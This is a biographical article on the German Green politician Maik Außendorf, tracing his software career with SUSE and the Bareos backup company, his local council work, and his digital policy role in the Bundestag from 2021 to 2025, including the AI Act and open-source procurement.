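# Maik Außendorf: from open-source entrepreneur to Green digital policy spokesperson in the Bundestag

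## Studies and career in the software business, 1992–2021

Maik Außendorf (born 17 August 1971) is a German mathematician, software entrepreneur and politician of Alliance 90/The Greens. He studied in Münster from 1992 to 1998, then worked for Siemens and, until 2003, for the Linux company SUSE. He co-founded the open-source firms dass IT in 2004 and Bareos in 2012. He sat on the town council of Bergisch Gladbach, east of Cologne, from 2014 to 2021. He was a member of the Bundestag from October 2021 to March 2025, where he was his party's digital policy spokesperson.

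The Bundestag is Germany's federal parliament. Members of the same party form a parliamentary group (Fraktion), which does the party's detailed policy work. Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Bundestagsfraktion's *Profil Dezember 2021* (2021), written for supporters, describes the group as also helping to oversee the government, even when Green ministers sit in it. A spokesperson speaks for the group on one subject and is not a member of the government by virtue of that post. Committees, made up of members from the different groups, work through bills before the whole house votes on them. Open-source software, which has been part of Außendorf's work throughout his career, is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on under its licence.

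### Mathematics and a neural network

After school and civilian service, then the alternative to military service, Außendorf studied mathematics and computer science at the University of Münster. OpenSanctions, which collects public data on office-holders, gives the dates of his studies as 1992 to 1998, taken from Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit. It also includes the Bundestag's own data, which list his birthplace as Hiltrup, now part of Münster, and his profession as "IT-Unternehmer" (IT entrepreneur).

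Außendorf finished his degree, the German Diplom, with a thesis. According to *Maik Außendorf*, a speaker biography from the Californian conference SoCal Linux Expo, he implemented an artificial neural network for it on Solaris, a commercial version of the Unix operating system, and on Linux, its free counterpart. The biography gives the programming language as "C+", presumably a mistake for C or C++.

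An artificial neural network is a program that learns a rule from examples, so that no programmer has to write the rule out. Each unit in it takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that shifts the sum, and f is the curve. The most common design of the 1990s, the multilayer perceptron, arranged such units in a few layers, each feeding the next. To train it, the program feeds in an example with a known answer and measures how far off the output is. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with the next example. This method, called backpropagation, is still the basis of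 training today.

People used neural networks where they had plenty of measurements and no good formula. Steelworks used them to set the forces in rolling mills, and refineries used them to predict the octane number of petrol blends. Banks tried them for credit checks, and computer scientists trained them to read printed letters and handwritten digits. A student could do useful work in this field in half a year. In a diploma thesis from Erlangen, *Integration von neuronalen Netzen in mathematische Prozeßmodelle mit objektorientierten Methoden*, Gälli (1996) combined neural networks with mathematical process models between February and August of that year.

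Descriptions of Außendorf's thesis have become grander over time. A 2022 speaker biography from KuppingerCole, a firm of IT analysts, gives the subject as "Artificial Neural Networks (AI)". In *Kandidatur für den Bundestag 2025*, his 2024 application to his party for another term, Außendorf simply called it a thesis on "KI", the German abbreviation for AI. The description is fair, since neural networks belong to AI. But the work came almost two decades before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and none of these biographies lists any later research on neural networks. The thesis is evidence that he had once programmed a network and knew the principle, but not that he has expertise in current systems. The Linux half of the thesis mattered more for what he did next.

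### Siemens and SUSE

His first job was with Siemens in Colombia, as a consultant for SAP, the German software that large companies use for accounting, purchasing and inventory. He joined SUSE in the Rhineland in 1999, so if the dates for his studies are right, he could not have stayed at Siemens much longer than a year.

SUSE (then written SuSE) sold one of the oldest commercial versions of Linux. Strictly, Linux is only a kernel, the core program that manages a computer's hardware. Companies such as SUSE combine it with system tools and applications to make an installable system. The first SUSE version appeared in early 1994, according to EPFL, a Swiss technical university.

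Außendorf joined SuSE during a period of fast growth. In *SuSE Linux AG Enlarges Board of Directors*, a company press release from about that time published by Linux Today, chief executive Roland Dyroff reported revenue of 22 million dollars, more than 250 staff, and growth from two to seven distribution and service centres within a year. Much of the demand came from businesses. When SuSE announced a new support centre in Bremen, it said that company system administrators increasingly wanted professional help, while private users got free installation support. Consultants like Außendorf served the business customers. According to SoCal Linux Expo, he handled customers' Linux projects from concept to installation, managed them, and ran a branch. He also co-wrote a Linux guide for managers for SuSE's publishing arm.

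The growth did not last. By the end of 2001 SUSE had five new business units and a new chief executive, Gerhard Burtscher, after what its *New business structure establishes basis for long-term profitability* (2001) called a "refocusing process". Außendorf left in 2003, the year the American software company Novell bought the SUSE brands.

Außendorf most likely also served as an employee representative during these years, at SUSE. This is an inference, because he told his party that he had co-founded a works council and chaired a general works council but gave neither the employer nor the dates. A works council is the body that employees of a German business elect to represent them, with legal rights to a say over matters such as working hours. Where one company has several works councils, they send delegates to a general works council for questions that concern the company as a whole. German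 works council law did not cover his job in Colombia, and from 2004 he was a managing director, whom the law does not count as an employee. SUSE also had several sites, so it could have had a general works council. The law also excludes senior managers who can hire and fire on their own authority, so if he held the office at SUSE, he did so either before he became branch manager or in a branch post without such powers.

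### dass IT and the Bacula fork

In 2004 Außendorf co-founded dass IT, which sold services for Linux and other open-source software. Eight years later its managing directors set up a second company to develop and market a single product, according to a letter from Bareos (2024) to business partners. Later short biographies tend to conflate the two companies. KuppingerCole, for instance, describes him as co-founder and managing director of two companies "from 2004", though the second was only founded in 2012.

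The product, Bareos, backs up whole networks of computers. *Heute*, an introduction to the software from the Chemnitzer Linux-Tage conference, lists its three parts as the Director, the Storage Daemons and the File Daemons (a daemon is a program that runs in the background). The Director holds the schedule and starts each job. A File Daemon on every protected machine reads the files and sends them over the network to a Storage Daemon, which writes them to hard drives, tape or the cloud. A database records where each version of a file is stored, so that an administrator can restore one deleted document or, after a disk failure, an entire machine. The company has named banks, Max Planck institutes and the Bavarian State Archives among its customers.

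Außendorf and his partners based Bareos on Bacula, a project that Kern Sibbald had started in January 2000. Bareos is a fork, meaning that its developers copied Bacula's code and took it in their own direction, as open-source licences allow. In 2008 Sibbald co-founded Bacula Systems, which later began to sell an enterprise edition with additional features. In ADMIN Magazine's *Better Backups*, the Bareos co-founders Jörg Steffens and Philipp Storz complained that work on the free edition had slowed to a contribution every few months. From 2010 Marco van Wieringen, a long-standing Bacula developer, had been collecting improvements that Bacula had not accepted or that were going only into the commercial edition. He kept them in a separate copy of the code, which became Bareos.

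That history explains why the sources give different founding dates. Storz's conference talk *Open Source Backup* dated the fork to 2010, when van Wieringen started his separate copy. Bareos counts from 12 December 2012, the date it celebrated in *13 Years of Open Source Backup* (2025). The first stable release followed in April 2013.

Sibbald objected to the fork, and the dispute produced the most direct record of Außendorf as a businessman. On 25 November 2013 Sibbald wrote to Bacula's mailing lists that a former consultant and a former reseller of Bacula Systems had developed Bareos in secret for three years, never offering their new features to Bacula. He also alleged serious copyright violations that months of work with the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which held Bacula's copyright, had not fully fixed. Außendorf (2013) replied the next day in *Bacula Status Report*, using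 a different address because the list had banned his usual one. He wrote that the corrections had concerned "formal things" in the version history and file headers, that Bareos had made every change the FSFE asked for, and that the FSFE had written on 12 August that it saw no further problems. In response to the charge of secrecy, he said that van Wieringen's copy consisted mainly of patches Bacula had rejected, and that keeping them privately had been the only way to preserve them.

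On Launchpad, a site for tracking software bugs, Bacula founder Sibbald repeated the copyright charge, alleged that proprietary code had been stolen, and objected that only one former Bacula developer had joined the fork. He and Außendorf each had a business to defend. They agreed that the Bareos files needed correcting, but disagreed about how serious the faults were and whether any remained by November. The FSFE's judgment would be the best evidence of whether faults remained. Außendorf could cite a dated message from the FSFE, but readers of the list had only his account of it. It is harder to tell whether Bacula had refused the code or never seen it. Some of the code may have been refused and some never offered, in which case each man was describing a different part.

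Außendorf was one of several people behind the company. *Jörg Steffens* (2017), a speaker page from the FOSDEM open-source conference in Brussels, describes Steffens as another founder, and the signature under Außendorf's 2013 message lists him among five managing directors. Van Wieringen led the development of the software. Außendorf appears in the record as a manager who answered critics and spoke to the press for the firm.

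### Earning money from free software

Anyone may copy Bareos without paying. Its licence, the AGPL, also requires anyone who distributes a changed version, or lets others use one over a network, to make the changed source code available on the same terms. The company therefore cannot charge for permission to use the code. Instead, it mainly sells subscriptions to installation packages that its staff update and test. It also sells support, consulting and training, some of it through partner firms abroad. The source code alone is of limited use to a bank or an archive, which needs a version that works on its own machines and someone to call when a restore fails.

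For the first two years of Bacula Systems, the free and commercial editions were identical, and the company earned its money from support. That "didn't work financially", Sibbald wrote in the message that Außendorf answered, because customers would pay for features and support together but not for support alone. The company then wrote extra features, mostly plug-ins, for paying customers only. In 2013 it committed to releasing its enterprise code to the free edition within five years, except for parts covered by other companies' licences.

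Außendorf promised the opposite, saying Bareos was "100% AGPL and will stay so". Sibbald remarked that the company had no choice because it had built on Bacula's code and was bound by Bacula's licence. He had a point, as a firm that starts from other people's AGPL code cannot close it off later. Bareos was still selling subscriptions in December 2025, thirteen years after its founding, and had just introduced trial access for organisations that wanted to test the packages first. This is good evidence that a company can survive this way, but it does not show how profitable the business has been.

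The firm also used the licence as a sales argument. Backups may have to remain readable for decades, and a customer who relies on one manufacturer's closed program can lose access to them if the manufacturer changes its terms or stops maintaining the product. Bareos argued that no manufacturer can cut off access in this way when the code is open. Außendorf, as managing director, called the product "transparent and future proof" in the same press release. He later made a similar case in parliament about public authorities' software.

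### Leaving the companies

When he was elected to the Bundestag in 2021, Außendorf sold his shares in the companies and resigned as managing director. The law did not require him to sell, since members of the Bundestag may keep a business if they follow the disclosure rules. But keeping the shares would have been awkward, because he wanted the state to use more open-source software and his old firm had public bodies among its customers. Both companies continued without him, and dass IT merged into Bareos on 3 September 2024. Bareos's letter announcing the merger lists Stephan Dühr, Jörg Steffens and Philipp Storz as managing directors, all of whom had held that post alongside him in 2013.

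## Local politics in Bergisch Gladbach and election to the Bundestag, 2009–2021

Außendorf joined the Greens in 2009, while he was running dass IT, and began working on Bergisch Gladbach's council committees the same year. He lists earlier representative roles on the works council, in pupils' and student bodies, and on the board of Junge Presse Nordrhein-Westfalen, an association for young journalists.

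### Expert citizen, 2009–2014

He first served as a *sachkundiger Bürger* (expert citizen), a resident who sits on a council committee without having won a council seat. Under the municipal code of North Rhine-Westphalia, Bergisch Gladbach's state, the council appoints expert citizens, usually on the proposal of its party groups. They can speak and vote in their committee but have no vote in the full council. Council members must outnumber them on every committee, and they may not sit on the finance committee.

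Despite the title, the code requires only that an "expert" be eligible to stand for the council. The arrangement lets a small group spread its work over more people, and it lets a party see how newcomers cope before nominating them.

The vote can matter because a council may leave some decisions to a committee. Bergisch Gladbach's *Geschäftsordnung für den Rat und die Ausschüsse des Rates*, the council's rules of procedure, has a separate paragraph on objections to such decisions. Under state law, the mayor or a fifth of the committee's members can object, which sends the matter to the full council.

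### Council member and group chairman, 2014–2021

Außendorf won a council seat in May 2014, when the Greens took 15.9% of the vote. He became their spokesperson for transport, the economy and finance. Councillors in German towns are volunteers who receive an allowance, and few can read every paper on every subject, so a party group relies on its spokespersons to study the proposals in their field and recommend how to vote.

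Transport was a large policy area in Bergisch Gladbach, a commuter town. According to the town's *Digitalstrategie* (2021), a draft plan for digital services, 30,700 people commuted out of the town, 16,500 of them to Cologne. Another 25,300 commuted in, and 22,400 commuted within the town. The town had a suburban railway and a tram line to Cologne but no long-distance station, and its centre had no motorway junction of its own.

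In the local election of 13 September 2020, the Greens rose to 28.7%, according to the state's official count, wahlergebnisse.nrw's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Stadt-/Gemeinderatswahl*. The conservative CDU came first with 36.2%, but the Greens, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal FDP together had 52.9%, up from 45.6% in 2014. The whole increase came from the Greens, since both partners had lost ground.

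The three parties had also jointly backed Frank Stein for mayor, and he won outright with 52.3% of the vote. *Endgültiges Ergebnis*, the final mayoral result on wahlergebnisse.nrw, lists 25,321 votes for Stein, within 200 of the three parties' combined total in the council election, so their voters had apparently accepted the alliance. Germans call this alliance an *Ampel*, or traffic light, after the parties' colours of red, yellow and green. The same three parties formed the federal government in December 2021.

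Außendorf became chairman of the Green group, which had won the most votes of the three coalition partners. He probably shared the post, as Green groups often have two chairs and the local party wrote in 2025 that Theresia Meinhardt had led the group for five years. A group chair negotiates with the coalition partners, tries to keep the group voting together in council, and usually gives its main speech on the budget.

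### The 2021 budget and four local projects

In his budget speech of 19 March 2021, *Haushaltsrede 2021* (2021), Außendorf told the council that the people of Bergisch Gladbach had decided to put climate protection, a change in transport policy and a better quality of life at the centre of local politics. He said the budget and the staffing plan already reflected these priorities. He also pointed to Ragnar Migenda, who on 1 March had become the first Green among the senior officials who run the administration under the mayor.

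The claim about what the people had decided was somewhat overstated. More than 70% of voters had chosen another party, and many SPD or FDP voters may have had other priorities. The coalition did, however, have the majority it needed to pass a budget.

Fabian Schütz (2021), speaking for the far-right AfD in the same debate, attacked two of the town's building plans. One was for a municipal school construction company, the Schulbau GmbH, which he said would escape the council's control. Such a company is meant to work faster because its managers can award contracts without waiting for the next committee meeting, but councillors see less of the daily decisions. Schütz's concern was valid but overstated, because state law allows a town to found a company only if the town secures adequate influence over it, particularly on its supervisory board.

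The town went ahead. Four years later, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Bergisch Gladbach wrote in its *Kommunalwahlprogramm 2025–2030* (2025) that the company was modernising and building schools "in Rekordtempo" (at record speed). The party was praising its own work before an election, and it did not address what the speed cost. But the objection clearly did not stop the company, which had plenty to do. The town had 36 schools, and in April 2021 some of them still lacked fast internet.

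Schütz also objected to the Stadthaus, a planned new office building for the administration. He wanted the town to check honestly whether it could renovate instead. The coalition's plan was still in place a month later, when the administration wrote in its draft digital strategy that it would review its procedures as part of the move.

There was less disagreement about Zanders, the insolvent paper manufacturer whose mill occupied a large site in the middle of the town. Schütz doubted that anyone could save the jobs, but he said the AfD had cooperated during the insolvency and trusted the town's planners to redevelop the land. The mill closed in 2021. In their 2025 programme, the Greens still described the sustainable neighbourhood they wanted there as a plan.

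The fourth project, a second track for the S11 suburban line to Cologne, was part of Außendorf's transport brief. Trains in both directions share a single track on the last stretch into Bergisch Gladbach, which limits how many can run and spreads delays between trains. A town council can only press for a new railway track and plan its own streets and land to accommodate it. By 2025 the Greens claimed that important groundwork had been done, but they still listed the second track as a top priority.

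None of these projects was Außendorf's alone, and he chaired the group for only about a year. By the next budget debate, on 14 December 2021, he was in Berlin, but the Grüne Fraktion im Rat der Stadt Bergisch Gladbach (2021) still treated the climate crisis as the main question for local policy, as he had in March.

### Party offices and two defeats

Alongside his council work, Außendorf sat on the board of the Greens' Bergisch Gladbach branch and was *Sprecher* of the district party in the Rheinisch-Bergischer Kreis. In the Greens' local organisations, a *Sprecher* is usually a chair, often one of two, rather than a spokesperson on a subject. He was also treasurer of the party's Middle Rhine region, around Cologne, and a delegate to the state party conference. He did not give his party dates for these posts.

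He first stood for the Bundestag in September 2013, while he was still an expert citizen and two months before his argument with Kern Sibbald over Bareos. He lost to the CDU's Wolfgang Bosbach, who had held the constituency since 1994. In 2017 he received 11,846 constituency votes, or 6.9%, and the CDU kept the seat with 40.0%. The Greens won 8.4% nationally in 2013 and 8.9% in 2017, too little for him to enter the Bundestag through the party list.

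### How a losing candidate can win a seat

Each voter in a federal election has two votes. The first goes to a candidate in one of 299 constituencies. In 2021, the candidate with the most first votes won the seat, even with far less than half. The second vote goes to a party's statewide list of candidates, and these votes decide how many seats each party should have.

To turn votes into seats, officials divide each party's second votes by a common number and round to the nearest whole number:

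seats for a party = v / d, rounded

Here v is the party's number of second votes and d is the common divisor. Suppose three parties with 52,000, 31,000 and 17,000 votes compete for ten seats. Dividing by 10,000 gives 5.2, 3.1 and 1.7, which round to 5, 3 and 2. If the results did not add up to ten, officials would adjust d until they did. Parties below 5% of the national vote normally get no seats.

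A party first fills its seats in a state with the candidates who won constituencies there. The remaining seats go to the candidates on its state list in order, skipping anyone who already has a seat. If a party has earned 20 seats in a state and won three constituencies, 17 list candidates get in. If all three winners are among the first 20 names on the list, the last seat goes to the person in 20th place. If the party's vote fell by half, that person would not get a seat, even with a strong local result.

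The actual calculation in 2021 had more stages. A party that won more constituencies in a state than its second votes justified kept the extra seats, and other parties received additional seats to restore proportionality. This increased the Bundestag from its basic size of 598 members to 736. The Bundestag changed these rules before the 2025 election.

A candidate who cannot expect to win a constituency therefore depends on the party's result and his or her place on the list. Party members or their delegates fix the order by secret ballot months before the election. The Greens reserve the odd-numbered places for women and open the even-numbered ones to everybody. The Greens' *Reserveliste* (2025) for the district council, drawn up after Außendorf had left the Bundestag, follows this pattern, with Ursula Ehren first and Außendorf second. Party posts like his make a candidate known to the people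 who vote on the list, but they do not guarantee a good place.

### Digital policy in the 2021 campaign

Außendorf went into the 2021 campaign with a career in software but no digital brief on the council. The town had applied to become a "Digitale Stadt" (digital town) in 2017 and was already carrying out a plan for online administration. Its draft strategy of April 2021, under the slogan "Die Papierstadt wird digital" (the paper town goes digital), recorded 1,123 desktop computers and 35,820 software licences. The law then required German authorities to offer their services online by 2022, but in Bergisch Gladbach only some departments had electronic files and the online payment system was still under construction. Under a heading on open source and open data, the draft had only the words "LoRaWAN und mehr" (LoRaWAN and more), a reference to a radio technology for sensors, and it included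 no plan to replace any of the software licences.

The national party, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, did have a programme for digital policy. Its *Argumentationshilfe Digitalisierung und Netzpolitik* (2021), a set of talking points for campaigners, called for faster digital public services and for transparent, non-discriminatory decision-making algorithms. It also called for digital tools to help cut emissions and for software, hardware and data centres to become more sustainable. Außendorf made both environmental points to his party in 2024.

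Local coverage put other subjects first. The *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, the regional newspaper, published a profile of him on 10 September with his views on mobility, gender-inclusive language and schools in the headline. The town's online news portal followed with a 26-question questionnaire on 21 September, five days before the election. Mobility had been his subject on the council for seven years, and the constituency's many commuters had more reason to ask a candidate about trains than software licences.

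### Third place and a seat

On 26 September 2021 Außendorf came third in the Rheinisch-Bergischer Kreis. The figures for the four leading parties come from wahlergebnisse.nrw's *Endgültiges Ergebnis* for the constituency:

| Party (candidate) | First votes | Second votes |
|---|---|---|
| CDU (Hermann-Josef Tebroke) | 52,714 (30.0%) | 48,224 (27.4%) |
| SPD | 39,827 (22.7%) | 44,429 (25.3%) |
| Greens (Maik Außendorf) | 31,626 (18.0%) | 32,285 (18.4%) |
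| FDP (Christian Lindner) | 29,576 (16.8%) | 24,373 (13.9%) |

Tebroke won the constituency, more than 21,000 votes ahead of Außendorf, who received 31,626 first votes. Außendorf entered parliament through the Greens' state list for North Rhine-Westphalia. List seats depended on second votes, and the 32,285 cast for the Greens in the constituency counted only as part of the party's statewide total. Nationally, the party rose to 14.8% and from 67 seats to 118, so candidates much lower on its state lists won seats than in 2017.

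Lindner, the national leader of the FDP, also entered through his party's state list. He finished 2,050 votes behind Außendorf but was first on the list, so he was certain of a seat once the FDP had cleared 5%. According to the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger*, four candidates from the area won seats.

The first votes give some idea of how Außendorf was doing as a local candidate, since supporters of smaller parties often give their first vote to someone with a better chance of winning. In 2017 he received about a quarter fewer first votes than his party received second votes. In 2021 the gap was 2%. His seven years on the council may have helped, as may the party's strength that year, which made a Green candidate seem more likely to win. The totals don't show which voters split their votes, so they can't be used to separate the two effects. Lindner received over 5,000 more first votes than the FDP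 received second votes, as one would expect of a party leader.

The new Bundestag first met on 26 October 2021. That year, Außendorf gave up his council seat, the chairmanship of the group and his companies.

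## Digital policy spokesperson in the Bundestag, 2021–2025

Außendorf entered the Bundestag as a member of the governing coalition of SPD, Greens and FDP. He became the Green group's spokesperson for digital policy, the field he had worked in before politics, and sat on the committees for digital affairs and for economic affairs. Coalition groups negotiate changes to the government's bills before the vote, so their spokespersons can influence a law more than most opposition members. These talks are usually confidential, so it is hard to tell who contributed what.

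### Posts and division of work

The Greens had five full seats on the Digital Committee. Außendorf held one in September 2022, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), and was on the Bundestag's list in May 2024, with a short gap in between. The Bundestag (2023) listed him on 8 November 2023 but not on 15 November or 13 December, by which time Leon Eckert had joined the Green members. Außendorf still spoke for the Greens at the December meeting.

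Außendorf shared the Greens' work on digital policy with colleagues. Tabea Rößner, who chaired the committee, also questioned the government on the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Tobias Bacherle asked about the same law and about biometric surveillance, and Sabine Grützmacher asked about blockchain and the costs and benefits of AI. Their party colleague Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the Green-led economy ministry, reported to the committee on the AI Act negotiations.

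Wikipedia's article on Außendorf also lists a position at the Federal Network Agency, which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. This was presumably a place on the advisory board, where members of the Bundestag sit with representatives of the state governments. The board advises the agency but does not make its regulatory decisions.

The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of the meeting on 13 December, records Außendorf's questions to Volker Wissing, the FDP minister for digital affairs and transport. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU had just complained that the government spread digital policy over too many ministries. Außendorf replied that he was glad it did, and said that each of the officials who had appeared that day had achieved more than the previous government's state minister for digital affairs. Brandl's side prevailed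 in 2025, when the next government created a separate digital ministry.

The federal company that funded mobile phone masts in areas without coverage was due to close at the end of 2025, and Außendorf then asked what would happen to its skilled staff. Wissing had no concrete plans but expected them to find other work easily. Außendorf also asked whether outside experts had first results on the effect of the government's digital strategy, and whether its "lever projects", such as electronic identity, were speeding up other projects. Wissing said the lever projects were making progress but gave no measurements.

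These questions from Außendorf, a member of the governing coalition, were friendly and mostly about implementation. Anke Domscheit-Berg, formerly of the Left Party's group, asked the hardest question on open source. She said only 0.5% of the ministry's software development contracts, worth 22 million euros in total, were for open source. Wissing wanted to raise the share but had no target.

### Online Access Act 2.0

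The first Online Access Act, passed in 2017, gave German authorities until 2022 to put their services online, and they missed the deadline by a wide margin. Much of the difficulty was internal, because thousands of authorities used different software and many still kept paper files. After a citizen filled in a form online, an official might still print it out or type the data into another system.

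Common standards address this by fixing how programs exchange data. If every town uses the same format for a name, an address and a date of birth, one online form can serve many towns, even when their offices use software from different companies. Without a standard, somebody has to build and maintain a separate connection for each product.

The 2024 reform, the Online Access Act 2.0, allows the federal government to set binding standards together with the states. Under it, federal authorities are also to give priority to open-source software when they buy new software. Außendorf told his party that he had worked on the law and that both measures would speed up digital administration, including in the towns of his district.

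This is more convincing for the standards than for the open-source rule. The rule binds federal authorities but not municipalities, and its wording ("should") allows exceptions. Bergisch Gladbach benefits only indirectly, for example if a federal authority pays for a program that the town can reuse. A legal preference also does not remove the cost of moving data and retraining staff, which often keeps an authority with its existing supplier.

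Außendorf also described the reform as correcting serious mistakes in a law by Horst Seehofer, a former CSU interior minister. But the law dates from 2017, when Thomas de Maizière was interior minister. Seehofer succeeded him in March 2018 and was responsible for much of the implementation.

The reform took more than a year to pass. The cabinet approved a bill in May 2023, and the Bundestag passed it in February 2024. In March the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, refused its consent. A mediation committee of both chambers worked out a compromise, which both approved in June, and the law took effect in July.

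Außendorf's part in it is plausible but hard to measure. In December 2023 he told the Digital Committee that "we" were negotiating the law, which could mean the whole coalition. The interior committee, on which he did not sit, was in charge of the bill. The priority for open source fits his earlier career and views, but other Greens and the coalition agreement also supported open source. His claim to a personal part rests on his own letter asking party members for another term.

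### The smart-meter law

The second law on his list concerned electricity. A smart meter records how much power a household uses at short intervals and sends the data on through a communications unit, the gateway. An old meter shows only the running total, so a supplier cannot easily charge less for power used at a windy hour. With a smart meter and a suitable tariff, a household can save money by shifting its consumption:

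saving = energy shifted × difference in price

Suppose an electric car needs 40 kilowatt-hours, and power costs 35 cents per kilowatt-hour in the evening but 20 cents at night. Charging at night saves 40 × 0.15 = 6 euros. It also uses wind power that might otherwise have no buyer.

Germany had planned for smart meters since 2016, but installation was slow. Installation would become mandatory only once the federal cybersecurity authority found that at least three independent manufacturers could supply certified devices, and a court challenge in 2021 caused further delay. The law to restart the digitalisation of the energy transition removed the three-manufacturer condition, set a timetable up to 2030 and capped the annual charge to consumers. The Bundestag passed it in April 2023, and it took effect in May.

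Außendorf wrote that he had secured open and standardised interfaces, the connections through which meters, appliances and apps exchange data. A household may have a heat pump, a car charger and solar panels from three manufacturers. If each manufacturer keeps its interface secret, the household may need three apps that cannot coordinate, or may have to buy everything from one company. Open interfaces let any developer write a program that controls all three devices. Außendorf had made a similar argument for Bareos, where open code kept customers from depending on one supplier.

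As with the Online Access Act, the evidence for his personal contribution is his own letter. His seat on the economic committee and his technical background make it credible that he dealt with interfaces. But the energy committee was in charge of this bill, and the Greens had energy specialists.

The benefits also depend on the household. Someone without an electric car or heat pump has little consumption to shift and still pays for the meter. Frequent readings can reveal when people are at home, so the data needs careful protection as more meters are installed. Außendorf told the committee in December 2023 that installation was moving faster, but it had started from a very low level, and at the end of 2024 only a few per cent of German connections had a smart meter.

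### The proposal for a digital sustainability law

On 2 December 2022, Rößner, Außendorf and colleagues called for a digital sustainability law in *Digitalisierung zum Treiber des Klimaschutzes machen!* (2022). Seven of the eight authors sat in the Bundestag and the eighth, Alexandra Geese, in the European Parliament. They argued that digital technology could help cut emissions, but only if the state also limited the resources the technology used.

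Their figures covered both sides:

| Subject | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of global greenhouse gas emissions from digital technology | 2–4% |
| Possible electricity use of digital infrastructure in Germany in 2030 | about 40 terawatt-hours, just under 6% of the total |
| Electronic waste in Germany | about 22 kg per person per year |
| Possible savings from digital technology in German industry | up to 65 million tonnes of CO₂ |

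The estimate for savings is the least certain, because it is an upper limit and depends on how companies use the technology. The paper acknowledged that researchers still needed common methods for measuring such savings. It also mentioned the rebound effect, where people use a technology more because it has become more efficient. For example, a video call saves emissions if it replaces a flight, but not if it is an additional meeting.

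Rößner and colleagues wanted data centres to run on renewable energy and supply their waste heat to nearby buildings, and suggested putting some in disused telephone exchanges. They also wanted phone companies to state on monthly bills how much energy each customer's data had used, and publicly funded software to carry a free licence, under the slogan "Public Money – Public Code". They pointed to France, which had passed three laws on sustainable digitalisation in 2021 alone.

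For AI, they proposed European standards for measuring energy consumption during both training and use, with manufacturers assessing the environmental effects of their own products until those standards existed. They also wanted public authorities to treat sustainability as a major criterion when buying AI. Because a few large companies dominated the market, they proposed compatible interfaces between commercial AI products so that customers could change supplier.

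The coalition never passed a digital sustainability law. Some of the paper's aims for data centres entered the Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, which sets rules on efficiency, renewable electricity and waste heat. That law also implemented European requirements, so the overlap is not evidence that the eight authors were responsible for those rules. The paper shows most clearly which positions Außendorf was willing to sign. Its AI section is more detailed than anything in his 2024 letter, but the paper was signed jointly and he may not have written that section.

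### Artificial intelligence

In that letter, Außendorf called transparency, traceability and reliable regulation essential, particularly for AI models. He described reuse, and especially open-source software, as a key to saving resources, above all with resource-intensive models. He also wanted Europe to have its own digital and AI infrastructure, as part of a policy of keeping key technologies such as steel, energy supply and semiconductors on the continent.

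The link between open source and energy is easiest to see with numbers. Training a large model takes far more computing power than adapting a finished one. If k companies each train their own model, and training takes an amount of energy T, they use k × T. If one company trains a model and lets the others adapt it, with an amount a for each adaptation, the total is:

T + k × a

If 20 companies each trained their own model at 1,000 megawatt-hours, they would use 20,000 megawatt-hours in total. If they instead adapted one shared model, at 10 megawatt-hours per adaptation, the total would be 1,200. These numbers are invented, but sharing a model reduces energy use whenever adaptation takes much less energy than training and the companies would otherwise have trained separate models.

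The calculation leaves out the energy used to answer users' questions, which can exceed the energy for training once a model has many users. Free access may increase usage, the rebound effect from the 2022 paper. Open source also does less for transparency in AI than in ordinary software. A programmer can read the source code of a backup program and follow what it does. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and publishing them does not explain why the model gave a particular answer.

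Michael Backes, who directs the CISPA research centre for information security, said at the committee's AI Act hearing on 26 September 2022 that AI systems were mostly black boxes and that nobody could reliably reconstruct how they reached their decisions. Traceability in Außendorf's sense was therefore partly a research problem, which a law could not solve just by requiring traceability. A law can still require developers to document their data and tests, which is a more modest form of transparency.

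The experts disagreed more sharply about regulation. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, shared the aim of European sovereignty but said the draft law tended to weaken his firm because it had to spend scarce resources on compliance. At a later hearing, the law professor Philipp Hacker warned that fixed compliance costs could leave the market to Google and Microsoft (*Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung*, Bundestag, 2023). If so, strict rules would hurt the European suppliers that Außendorf wanted to strengthen. But Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI had argued in 2022 that clear rules gave small companies legal certainty and held foreign competitors to the same standards. Both effects are possible, and which is larger depends on how many duties fall on small firms.

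The draft's effect on open source was also disputed. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI, told the 2022 hearing that the draft could make developers liable for what others did with their freely published code. By December 2023 the negotiators had agreed an exception for open-source models. Asked about it in committee, Brantner, a Green member of the government, said the German government viewed the exception critically. She was more sceptical on this point than Außendorf was about open source in general.

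The final AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy consumption. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. Außendorf's two aims therefore conflict in the law, because developers of the models he preferred on environmental grounds usually do not have to provide the energy figures needed to check whether he was right.

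Außendorf did not speak at the 2022 hearing, so none of these experts was replying to him. Grützmacher and Bacherle asked the Greens' questions. When the committee discussed the result of the AI Act negotiations in December 2023, Rößner and Bacherle spoke for the group. Rößner welcomed the agreement for creating legal certainty and asked how Germany would organise supervision with about 200 product safety authorities. At the same meeting, Wissing called AI the great "game changer", but Außendorf then asked him about other subjects. Außendorf was also a member of the committee when it held hearings on generative AI in May 2023 and on the AI Act in May 2024, but that does not show that he spoke at them.

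The Bundestag could influence the AI Act only indirectly, because the member states' governments and the European Parliament negotiated it. Members of the Bundestag could question ministers and pass motions. On 13 October 2023 they debated one motion from the CDU/CSU and one from the AfD for almost 70 minutes, then referred both to committees (Bundestag, *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung*, 2023).

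Außendorf said little about extreme AI risks, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. In his letter he promised to "manage risks" of digital technology, but by that he meant high resource use, opaque systems and dependence on foreign suppliers. On 15 November 2023 the committee discussed the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments had considered some of the extreme risks. That was one of the meetings for which he was not on the list of members.

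### The 2025 election and afterwards

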